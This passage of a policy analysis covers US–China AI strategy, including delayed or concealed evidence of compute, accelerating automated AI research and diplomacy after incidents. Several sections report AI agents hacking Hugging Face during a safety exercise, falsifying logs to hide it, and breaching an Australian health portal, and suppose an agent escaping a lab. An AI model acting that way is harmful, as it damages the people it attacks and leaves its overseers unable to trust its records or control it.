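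The rule depends on an accurate estimate of the doubling time. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, measures AI progress by how long the tasks that AI can complete would take a skilled person. In early 2026 two of its forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. With a one-year delay, those revisions would lower the trigger from 22 per cent of the tipping value to 13 or 16 per cent. Planners who assumed a doubling time of seven months when it was actually four would have their policy ready about five months late.

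A low trigger also causes more false alarms, because the growth may stop before it reaches the tipping value. If each doubling has an 80 per cent chance of arriving on time, a trigger at half the tipping value will be premature one time in five. A trigger at one-eighth is three doublings away from the tipping value, so it will be premature about half the time. Errors in the data add to the problem. Epoch's 90 per cent range for smuggling through 2025 runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. That spread is nearly two and a half doublings, almost as large as the adjustment for a year's delay.

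Shortening the delay, where possible, is therefore better than lowering the trigger. With a four-month doubling time, cutting the delay from 12 months to six would let a government raise the trigger from 13 to 35 per cent of the tipping value. A government that can't shorten the delay can still reserve the early trigger for steps that require few resources.

### What a rival can hide

Delayed evidence is old by the time it arrives, and concealed evidence may never arrive. In the earlier example, hiding a programme cut the chance of an alarm from 70 to 20 per cent, so a silent signpost lowered the estimated probability of a programme only from 10 per cent to about 9. Seven independent signposts would all have to stay silent to bring that probability below 5 per cent, whereas one would be enough if the rival hid nothing. Concealment also makes an alarm weaker evidence. If the false-alarm rate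 stays at 10 per cent, an alarm is only twice as likely with a hidden programme as with no programme, and it raises the probability from 10 to 18 per cent, compared with 44 per cent if the rival hid nothing.

Chip factories are among the hardest things to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think that factories capable of making frontier AI chips are too large and complex for anyone to build secretly today. Only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips.

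Very large data centres also stand out because they use so much power, but this signpost is getting weaker. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports that chips deliver about 1.6 times more computing per watt each year. At that rate, a site with a given power supply can do about four times as much computing after three years. Inspectors who kept the same power threshold would overlook larger and larger programmes.

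A better algorithm has no physical form to observe, and a country that rents computing power abroad needs no data centre at home. Models that a laboratory keeps for its own use are also difficult to detect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that a violator could delay any effect outsiders would notice by using AI inside one organisation, for example to do AI research.

Beijing has similar difficulty getting evidence about American AI work. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* notes that OpenAI published detailed information on GPT-3's design and training in 2020, and Google published research in 2022 on how computing power and data affect a model's abilities. It urges laboratories to resume publishing such research. Chinese analysts who see less than they once did may assume the worst, as some Americans do about China.

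### How large a secret programme could become

Chip smuggling is the best available evidence, because it is a covert build-up that has already happened. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total and roughly what the American laboratory xAI had at the time. Indictments and press reports account for nearly 300,000. To estimate the rest, Epoch assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 per cent of the diverted chips, with a median of 25 per cent. It based the median partly on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling. The estimate depends heavily on the assumed detection rate, since 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as 80 per cent.

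Epoch checked the estimate by counting chips in two ways. Counting them as they left legitimate suppliers gave a median of 530,000, and counting sales by dealers inside China gave 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, though some of the same cases appear in both counts.

Most smuggled chips probably serve ordinary companies in scattered data centres, so the total does not show how large a single secret project could be. Koopmanschap and Barten put the detection limit at 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, assuming that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a site is concealed, they cannot rule out a size of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. As a rough upper limit, they estimate that about a million chips may still have no identified owner after further tracing. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on one open-source analysis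 and that intelligence agencies may do better.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, considers a much more determined effort at concealment. The scenario recommends a US–China agreement to slow AI development, and its analysis estimates how much AI compute China could hide in violation of the deal. A passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A* assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that both countries act competently. It estimates, with 80 per cent confidence, that China could then hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

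That is a small share of the scenario's world supply, but more than twice what Epoch thinks smugglers had moved by the end of 2025. Whether it would be dangerous depends on how long the hidden project would take to produce something decisive. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who helped write the scenario, reports a calculation that this would take more than ten years. The calculation assumes that the project has far less compute than everyone else and that the agreement restricts research into better algorithms. One commenter asked what would stop a secret project from rediscovering the forbidden algorithms, which might shorten the ten years considerably. The AI Futures Project concedes that its team had different intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

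### Two intelligence failures in opposite directions

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first Sputniks. That December, US intelligence judged that the missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash programme. In August 1958, it estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs in 1961, or 1962 at the latest. In September 1961, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), an intelligence estimate that the State Department later published, put the number of launchers at 10 to 25.

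American analysts had seen a rapid start and assumed that production would follow. According to a CIA (1975) history, they were wrong because of a major gap in information, which spies, intercepted communications and photographs closed only in late 1961. The analysts' assumptions were also at fault, because British intelligence had very similar raw material and produced more accurate ICBM estimates. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, new satellite pictures and reports from the Soviet officer Oleg Penkovsky did not immediately change the estimates in 1961 because they clashed so sharply with what analysts expected.

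Old evidence about a growing programme normally makes it look too small. Analysts who correct for this by projecting growth can overestimate the programme if the growth does not occur, as happened with the missile gap. The trigger rule has the same weakness. Planners who use it should therefore look for signs that the rival is building what it could build, such as launch sites in 1960 or data centres now.

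American intelligence made the opposite error about Soviet biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning them in April 1972. Ken Alibek, a former deputy chief of the programme's main civilian agency, describes in *Biohazard* how the secret programme grew to more than forty sites over the next twenty years. The first major defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, left in October 1989, 17 years after the signing, according to CISSM (2013), a University of Maryland research centre.

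*Under the Microscope*, a study of declassified American documents, finds that the main cause was the ambiguity of the research, since work on dangerous microbes can serve medicine and defence as well as weapons. Intelligence agencies also gave the subject low priority and were prone to mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival thinks as you do. The United States had given up its own offensive programme, so they could easily imagine that Moscow had too. A declassified CIA assessment noted that the Soviets could limit their programme to research that might pass as defensive, yet produce enough for weapons within months of starting production.

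AI resembles both cases. Satellites can find large data centres, much as they found missile sites, but the same chips can serve customers or train a dangerous model. Counting chips will therefore settle arguments about China's capacity sooner than arguments about its intentions. Mirror imaging may also mislead analysts in the opposite direction this time. Many American laboratories are trying to build AGI, so American analysts may be too quick to assume that Chinese laboratories have the same goal.

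Deceiving a rival can encourage its programme. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a book review, describes an American campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a clandestine programme. The campaign may have strengthened a Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped, which encouraged the Soviet programme. If the American government exaggerated its secret AI projects to discourage Beijing, it might instead convince Beijing to race.

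### Acting on late or missing evidence

Independent sources helped dispel the belief in a missile gap, and human sources could provide much of the evidence about a rival's AI programme. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that a data centre needs researchers, cooling technicians, hardware vendors and many others, any of whom may talk. It suggests that whistleblowers would be especially valuable to foreign inspectors, who have few other ways to learn what happens inside a country. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance with limits on research, some aimed at covert projects and others at declared laboratories or chips. It ranks them by an informal judgement of costs and benefits.

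More sources also produce more false alarms. If each of three independent signposts has only a 20 per cent chance of detecting a rival's hidden programme, there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one will detect it. But if each gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, there is also a 27 per cent chance of at least one false alarm when there is no programme. Human sources may also know only part of a programme. Even managers in the civilian part of the Soviet programme lacked the clearance to know about the highest-level decisions, so a defector might describe the work accurately without knowing what it was for.

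Reciprocal transparency could remove much of the delay in getting evidence about declared sites. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could audit. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. According to the UN brief, self-reporting would not be enough. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubts that even verified totals, such as the computing used to train a model, would be enough when cheating could bring a strategic advantage. Inspectors would need to know more about what the chips were doing, and both governments would worry about revealing commercial and military secrets.

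Such a system would still miss undeclared sites, though controls on new chips would stop the problem from growing. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would need to search for hidden sites only at the start of the agreement. Washington can prepare for verification before any treaty exists, and IFP, the think tank that estimated China's use of rented compute, recommends using the US–China AI dialogue to develop the measures.

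Some policies work even if the evidence never arrives, such as the Rideout strategy's resilient data centres and better protection for model weights. IFP wants government agencies to agree on standards for that protection and to test them in a government facility. But the government has to keep paying for such precautions, even in years when there is nothing to detect.

An agreement can also be designed to survive some cheating. The AI Futures Project proposes letting monitored compute keep growing, so that a hidden project would fall further behind and be less dangerous. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls this extra compute "dry tinder" because both countries could quickly redirect it to the restricted research if the agreement collapsed. A larger monitored supply would therefore make a collapse more dangerous.

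## Automated AI research as a trigger for a new security posture

Planners who base a trigger on past growth will act too late if growth speeds up. AI progress could speed up if AI systems took over much of the work of building better AI, so some strategists treat automated AI research as a trigger for changing a country's whole security posture.

The argument for treating automated AI research as a trigger is that as AI does a growing share of AI research, progress speeds up and a short lead becomes a large one. On this view, governments should change their security posture before that happens, because afterwards the country behind may be unable to catch up and the country in front may be unable to keep control of its own systems.

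### How a four-month lead could grow

Suppose two countries progress at the same pace, with one four months ahead. The leader's AI systems then start doing much of its research, making that research *k* times as fast. In the four months the follower needs to reach the same point, the leader makes 4*k* months of progress, measured at the old pace. The gap is then 8 months if *k* is 2, and 40 months if *k* is 10. Forty months is about the time from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to March 2026.

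If the follower then speeds up by the same factor, the gap stops growing. The follower still reaches each of the leader's systems four months later, but at any given moment the leader's systems are much further ahead than before. If the follower can't speed up, perhaps because it lacks chips, the gap grows by another *k* − 1 months every month.

A very high *k* may be hard to reach, because speeding up some parts of a job doesn't speed up the rest. At Anthropic, Claude writes code so fast that human review has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If AI makes 80 per cent of research ten times faster and the rest no faster, work that took 100 days takes 28. *k* is then about 3.6, and the four-month lead becomes 14 months instead of 40.

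Chips could be another constraint. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If good ideas have to wait for chips, adding AI researchers will mostly lengthen the queue. Some better algorithms also help only in larger training runs. According to The Decoder, Anthropic lists energy and chip shortages among the possible causes of a stall in progress, but considers a stall unlikely. If these limits do hold back progress, *k* will depend on how many chips a country has, which strengthens the case for export controls.

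Fast copying would also keep the gap between leader and follower small. If the follower can steal each new system one month after the leader builds it, the gap cannot exceed one month, however long the original lead was. A leader with poor security would therefore run the risks of very fast progress and keep little of the advantage.

The acceleration may also be narrow. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely to come first in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. A country could then be 40 months ahead in programming but only a few months ahead in designing aircraft. This narrowness is less reassuring for cyber operations, which consist largely of programming.

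### How much of the research AI does

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in September 2026. It divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, from designing experiments to fixing broken training runs. Claude then used internal records, such as Slack messages, to rate how much of each task AI did on an Epoch AI scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (no human involvement). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains the two most important levels: at level 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises.

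The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that Claude led 1 per cent of the work in March and 26 per cent in August. It also reports that by August AI was collaborating on or leading more than 90 per cent of the work, but none of it had reached level 5.

Claude was rating its own contribution, which is an obvious weakness. Anthropic compared the ratings with those of its staff, and they exactly matched 59 per cent of the time, whereas two employees rating the same task matched only 35 per cent of the time. Claude's ratings therefore look no worse than human ratings, which are not very consistent.

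The effect of the 26 per cent on the speed of research is harder to estimate. If Claude did that share of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Epoch AI's own ratings suggest that people still do the most consequential work, such as choosing research topics, deciding which models to release and allocating chips.

OpenAI announced its own milestone that month, saying in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it now had an automated "research intern". By this it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that this figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.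 Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention.

Cunningham and colleagues cite outside research with mixed results. In a study by Si and colleagues (2025), researchers rated AI-generated ideas for AI research highly compared with human ones. Trehan and Chopra (2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in choosing ideas and in carrying them out.

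### Whether progress has sped up

AI could do much more of the research without making progress much faster. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

In a survey, Anthropic's employees reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company described in April. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI had made their work about 1.55 times as fast. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and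 how it framed the questions. METR also thought the report had overlooked the chance that research would speed up substantially before AI fully automated it. A trigger set at full automation could therefore come too late.

METR then studied Anthropic between August and October 2026, using internal data, interviews and the scores of unreleased models. According to Globaia, a website that charts AI trends, METR reported on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. At those speeds, a four-month lead would put a rival still working at the old pace 5 to 12 months behind.

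METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. From this, the AI Futures Project calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That is below two, so METR's estimate is compatible with what Anthropic said in August.

The estimate depends on which models are included. Before October 2025, Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After that they gained about 29 a year, or 1.9 times as many. When METR added other companies' models, the ratio fell to 1.4. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that evidence could help other developers speed up.

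AI progress can also speed up for reasons other than automated research. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models. These models were trained in a new way, and the publication of DeepSeek's R1 showed how soon a rival could learn to do the same. A trigger based on pace alone would have gone off then too, although the leader had gained no lasting advantage.

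The data also don't show whether Anthropic's speed-up was a single jump or the start of a loop in which each gain speeds up the next. If the pace stays at two, 2027 will bring roughly two years of progress. If there is a loop, the AI Futures Project's model predicts four to five years, and all six of its authors expect an AI at some point in 2027 that can do all of an AI company's coding and match the research judgement of its best people. Three months earlier, even the most bullish of them had given a pace this fast less than a 4 per cent chance.

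Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Without more people or chips, this loop keeps accelerating progress only if it outweighs the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. On past data, doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises the capabilities index by about 4.5 points, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15 per cent more productive.

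To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues accepted the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Spread over the 16 points that separate two of Anthropic's models, that gain works out at about 9 per cent a point. Redwood's guess of a 1.55-fold gain would give under 3 per cent. Both results are well below 15 per cent, although they stress that their inputs are rough and that the figure is probably rising. Cunningham also worked on METR's November assessment, so the two studies are not fully independent.

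A government need not wait for this debate to end, because automated research can multiply a lead even without a feedback loop. Doubling the speed of research and holding it there is enough to double the lead.

### Comparing three triggers

The third measure, after the share of research and the pace of progress, is the length of task that AI can finish unaided. METR measures the length of a software task by how long it takes a skilled person, and an AI agent's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on 50% of attempts. That horizon rose from two seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, and since 2023 it has doubled about every 129 days.

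METR considers time-horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's description of Mythos Preview as "at the upper end" of what it can measure. If the trend continued, the horizon passed a 40-hour working week in mid-September 2026, but METR's current tasks could not have confirmed it. Suppose a government wants a new posture in place before AI can do a month's work (about 160 hours) and needs a year to detect the change and respond. By the rule for setting triggers early, it should set the trigger at about 22 hours, which is also above the 16 hours that those tasks can reliably measure.

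| Trigger | Latest reading | Who can observe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of research that AI leads | 26 per cent at Anthropic in August 2026 | The laboratory itself | The share can rise without much faster progress |
| Sustained acceleration | About twice the earlier pace at Anthropic, possibly 1.3 to 3 times | Evaluators inside the laboratory, or anyone who tests released models, with a delay | It takes months to tell from a single jump |
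| Length of unaided tasks | At least 16 hours in spring 2026 | Anyone with access to the model and long enough tasks | Current tests are too short |

Most of the evidence on automated AI research comes from the AI labs. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes this evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" and warns that an extreme acceleration may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress publicly. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* reports that Anthropic has urged other developers to publish figures like its own.

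Such a law would help Washington watch American companies but would not require Chinese laboratories to disclose anything. Beijing can read Anthropic's public index, so it may learn that American companies are nearing the trigger well before Washington learns the same about Chinese laboratories.

American officials could still measure how fast Chinese models are improving after their release, but they should compare scores as well as dates. Suppose American models are eight months ahead and start improving twice as fast, while Chinese models keep improving at the same rate. The gap in scores will start to widen immediately, but for the next eight months each new Chinese model will still match an American one from eight months earlier. The lag in months will grow only once Chinese models reach the level at which American progress sped up. If the speed-up began in October 2025, CAISI's estimate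 of an eight-month lag in April 2026 came too early to reveal it.

Even with inside access, METR reported the change in Anthropic's pace about 13 months after it began. A rival that had stayed at the old pace for those 13 months would have fallen from four months behind to 17. This delay is the best argument for changing some policies before anyone can prove that a lead is multiplying.

Of the three, sustained acceleration is the best trigger for a major change of posture because it comes closest to measuring *k*. The share of research that AI leads is more useful as an early signal, since it rose from 1 to 26 per cent while people were still arguing about the pace. But it is easy to manipulate: a company that feared intervention could rate borderline tasks as level 3 instead of level 4, and few outsiders could say it was wrong. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes measures that may be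 harder to manipulate, including how researchers spend their time and how much of a laboratory's research budget goes to capital.

A rise in the share of AI research that is automated would justify steps that are useful under any later security posture, such as tighter security for model weights, longer test tasks and regular access for outside evaluators. The possible postures conflict with each other, and a confirmed acceleration of AI research would justify choosing one.

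### Four responses to the same evidence

If evaluators confirm that American laboratories are working at three times their old pace, enough to turn a four-month lead into a 12-month one, the government could respond with secrecy and state control. China could cut that lead to three months if it could steal American systems within a month of their completion. Companies alone may be unable to stop a determined foreign intelligence service, and a government could impose one security standard on all of them. But secrecy would probably shut out evaluators such as METR, whose evidence the government needs. Beijing might also see a state takeover as a bid for dominance, which is meant to trigger sabotage under the MAIM strategy.

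A second response is to race faster. If small leads multiply into large ones, losing one does more harm. An American pause of eight months would turn a four-month lead into a four-month deficit, and at *k* = 10 that deficit could grow to 40 months. President Trump's position is closest to this response. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that he dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax" and rejected new rules.

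The main objection is that a higher *k* also leaves less time to make each system safe. At *k* = 10, a year of progress takes about five weeks. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic used about 6 per cent of its research computing for safety, by a conservative count. The AI Futures Project thinks no company is on track to keep a superhuman AI researcher aligned with human intentions. If that is right, winning the race would not make the United States safe.

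Many people inside the laboratories prefer a third response, a paced slowdown. In 2026, employees of frontier AI companies signed a public statement, "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the list shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, about three-quarters of them from Anthropic and OpenAI (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). They included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who in September called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). Days later, Dario Amodei published an essay asking for government regulation and a broader slowdown across the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang, then still running Nvidia, argued that companies would pace themselves safely.

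A slowdown limits *k* directly. If both countries stayed at the old pace, a four-month lead would remain four months, and safety researchers would have more time for each new system. If only American companies slowed down, their lead would shrink, so a unilateral slowdown works only while the lead lasts.

Even a partial slowdown can be hard to achieve. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, after finding signs of dangerous hacking ability. Over the following week, the computing power used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models, so the total hardly changed. Limits on one model may therefore mostly redirect research, while limits on total computing power would be more effective but would cost companies much more.

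The fourth response is to negotiate with Beijing, which addresses the worry about slowing down alone. Anthropic has called for a verifiable global mechanism to slow or pause frontier development, and the AI Futures Project wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. The best time to negotiate is before the lead multiplies. While the lead is four months, both governments can imagine losing the race, so both have something to gain from limits. If it grew to 40 months, the leader would have little reason to accept limits, and the follower might see sabotage as its only protection.

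Time is the main obstacle to a full treaty, which would come far too late if verification takes five years to develop and the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. Automated research also happens inside laboratories, where inspectors would find it hardest to tell permitted work from forbidden work. As a smaller first step, both governments could collect automation figures from their own laboratories and exchange them through the dialogue they agreed to in September. Either side could falsify its figures, so each would still need to check the other's figures against the pace of its model releases.

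## Events that could move the two countries toward cooperation

An accident or a scare can create an opportunity tipping point, at which both governments accept a policy they would have refused a month earlier. The same event can also turn the governments against each other. The outcome depends largely on whether both can find out what happened and talk about it within hours.

### Five kinds of event

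An AI agent could cause damage across a border, for example by escaping from an American laboratory and shutting down a Chinese hospital. Washington would want Beijing to know quickly that this was an accident, and Beijing would want to know how to stop the agent. But Beijing might not believe the explanation. When agents built with OpenAI models broke into the model-hosting platform Hugging Face in July 2026, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to VOA. Investigators would need such logs to tell an accident from an attack. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that American laboratories' close work with Washington reinforces Beijing's view of them as part of the national-security state.

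Terrorists or criminals could use AI to attack either country. Hass and Chan, in *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, warn of "safety arbitrage", in which attackers look for the least restrictive model available in either country. Strict rules in one country would achieve little without similar rules in the other. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) argues that neither country could manage such misuse alone. People would probably blame the country that the model came from. If the attackers had used a Chinese open-weight model, many Americans would hold Beijing responsible for letting a company publish it. AsiaOne reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent already talks of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks.

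Developers could find evidence that they are losing control of an AI system. Neither government gains from an AI that nobody can control, and a real example may persuade officials whom theory has not. Helen Toner of CSET calls the Hugging Face attack "by far the most visceral evidence" so far of what losing control could look like. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports her view that honestly showing China such evidence could influence it a great deal. But people can read the evidence differently. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. A Chinese official who saw alarming American test results might suspect a trick to make China slow down.

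AI could also bring the two armed forces close to a clash, for example by inventing an intelligence report. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) mentions a false AI-generated report that nearly started a war between the two countries in spring 2026, during the American operation against Iran. That claim needs confirmation. Armed forces usually keep near misses secret, so one may frighten a few officials without creating public support for an agreement. If a near miss becomes public, though, each government will feel pressure to blame the other.

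Reaching near parity would change what each country gives up by accepting limits. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it leaves China permanently in second place. If the two countries were level, a joint limit would leave neither behind. But parity also makes winning look possible. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is already close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks. Parity is also hard to recognise because the evidence arrives late.

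### What the Cuban missile crisis can show

In October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, while messages between their leaders took hours to arrive. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

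The crisis probably helped by giving leaders a reason to finish a treaty, but they also drew on years of earlier work. Negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958 and had got stuck on inspections, which the United States wanted in order to tell underground tests from earthquakes. Those talks had shown leaders that they could agree on a ban if it left out underground tests, as the 1963 treaty did.

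The arms race continued, and both countries carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty than before it, all underground. But the hotline lasted. War on the Rocks recounts that Washington used it to avoid miscalculation during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, and that it eventually led to a 1987 agreement to set up centres for reducing nuclear risk. In 2013 the two countries extended the centres' work to cyber crises. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election.

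One case shows that two hostile nuclear powers can go from a crisis to an agreement within a year, but not how often they will. US–China relations provide a counterexample. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two countries had a way to talk.

The Cuban missile crisis also favoured agreement because both leaders knew what had nearly happened and their governments controlled the weapons. An AI accident, by contrast, may begin inside a private company, and experts may argue about its cause for months. Asia Society expects AI to have no equivalent of Trinity, the 1945 test of the first nuclear weapon, that would get both governments' attention.

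### The diplomatic record since 2024

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the administration changed in Washington. Asia Society blames this on both sides sending diplomats and generalists who had neither technical expertise in advanced models nor authority over them.

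Presidents Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry said they had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, but Washington did not at first publish a matching formal statement. Bessent spoke of a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

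In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their internal models had hacked other organisations. In one incident, nearly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Both companies paused training on new models, then largely resumed after strengthening their safeguards.

Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York, where American officials proposed that the countries notify each other of AI incidents affecting national security. The presidents then agreed on a channel for such incidents and a continuing dialogue, and CBS News reported that they would also speed up work on military crisis communications. According to the American readout, the two sides would exchange views on AI again by November. The Chinese readout referred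 more generally to preventing misuse and keeping AI under human control.

Over the next ten weeks, the two governments talked more about accidents but also placed more restrictions on each other's companies. The military entries in the table below come from The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Direction |
|---|---|---|
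| 2–3 November | Defence officials discuss crisis communications in Washington | Cooperation |
| 16 November | Washington tightens chip exports and remote access to chips | Competition |
| 18–20 November | Officers discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air, in Shanghai | Cooperation |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss human control of military AI | Cooperation |
| 30 November | US departments warn American companies of growing risks in China | Competition |
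| 1 December | A senior Pentagon official denies that Washington wants to strangle China | Cooperation |
| 1 December | China's Commerce Ministry accuses Washington of "malicious smearing" | Competition |

The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the chip rule. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a brief hug and an hour of friendly talks. But Beijing called the limits on remote access "economic coercion", according to WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*.

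The two countries can therefore cooperate on accidents before they settle their dispute over chips. So far, though, this has been a fairly easy test, because the new agreements require neither country to do anything burdensome. A written understanding has been harder to reach. In late November the two militaries were still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing had revealed after the September visit. Progress was slow because members of the American administration disagreed.

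The next test is the leaders' meeting at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, the same month Congress plans to finish a defence bill. UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress* reports that proposals for the bill include tracking licensed chips and giving Congress more oversight of chip licences for China. If Beijing still agrees to new safety measures in Miami, planners will have better evidence that the two tracks can stay separate.

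### Whether the incidents caused the cooperation

The incidents can't have caused the dialogue, because the presidents agreed to it in May and the attack on Hugging Face came in July. Fear of what AI could do may still have contributed. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos model from the public to keep hackers from exploiting it, and Treasury officials said before the summit that threats from non-state actors would be on the agenda. The dialogue also grew out of trade negotiations that Bessent was leading, so a general improvement in relations may also have helped.

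The incidents are more likely to have influenced the proposed incident channel. In May, Bessent talked mainly about keeping models out of the wrong hands, but by September his side was proposing that each government tell the other when something went wrong. That shift could well reflect a change in officials' views over the summer. However, Kyle Chan of Brookings had recommended an emergency hotline before the May summit, and in late August Bessent's reported agenda still centred on non-state actors.

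Suppose, with invented numbers, that the September summit had a 50 per cent chance of producing a channel without the incidents and an 80 per cent chance with them. If the incidents never discouraged an agreement, then 30 of every 80 channels that emerged after them, or about 38 per cent, would not have emerged otherwise. The incidents deserve less credit if a channel was already likely in May. A planner would have only weak evidence for assuming that the next accident will produce the next agreement.

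The summer's incidents were also only a mild test of the risk that the two countries would blame each other. The best-known victims were an AI platform and an Australian government portal, so neither Washington nor Beijing had to explain an attack on the other.

### What Beijing wants from the talks

Chinese officials support talks on AI safety but worry about how Washington will use them. In July, Xi said that AI must remain under human control and opposed "overstretching the national security concept". Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technology, according to The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026).

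In a post around the beginning of September, China Central Television set two conditions. The talks should distinguish a genuine security threat from technological competition, and Washington should first show that any rules apply equally to American companies. The broadcaster suggested third-party audits of companies such as Anthropic.

The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition, citing state investigations of OpenAI and an Illinois law that will require independent audits from January 2028. That assessment is generous, since a state law with audits more than a year away is weak evidence of federal policy. The first condition is a sensible start, but the two governments would draw the line in different places. Washington calls its chip controls a security measure, while Beijing sees them as an attempt to hold China back.

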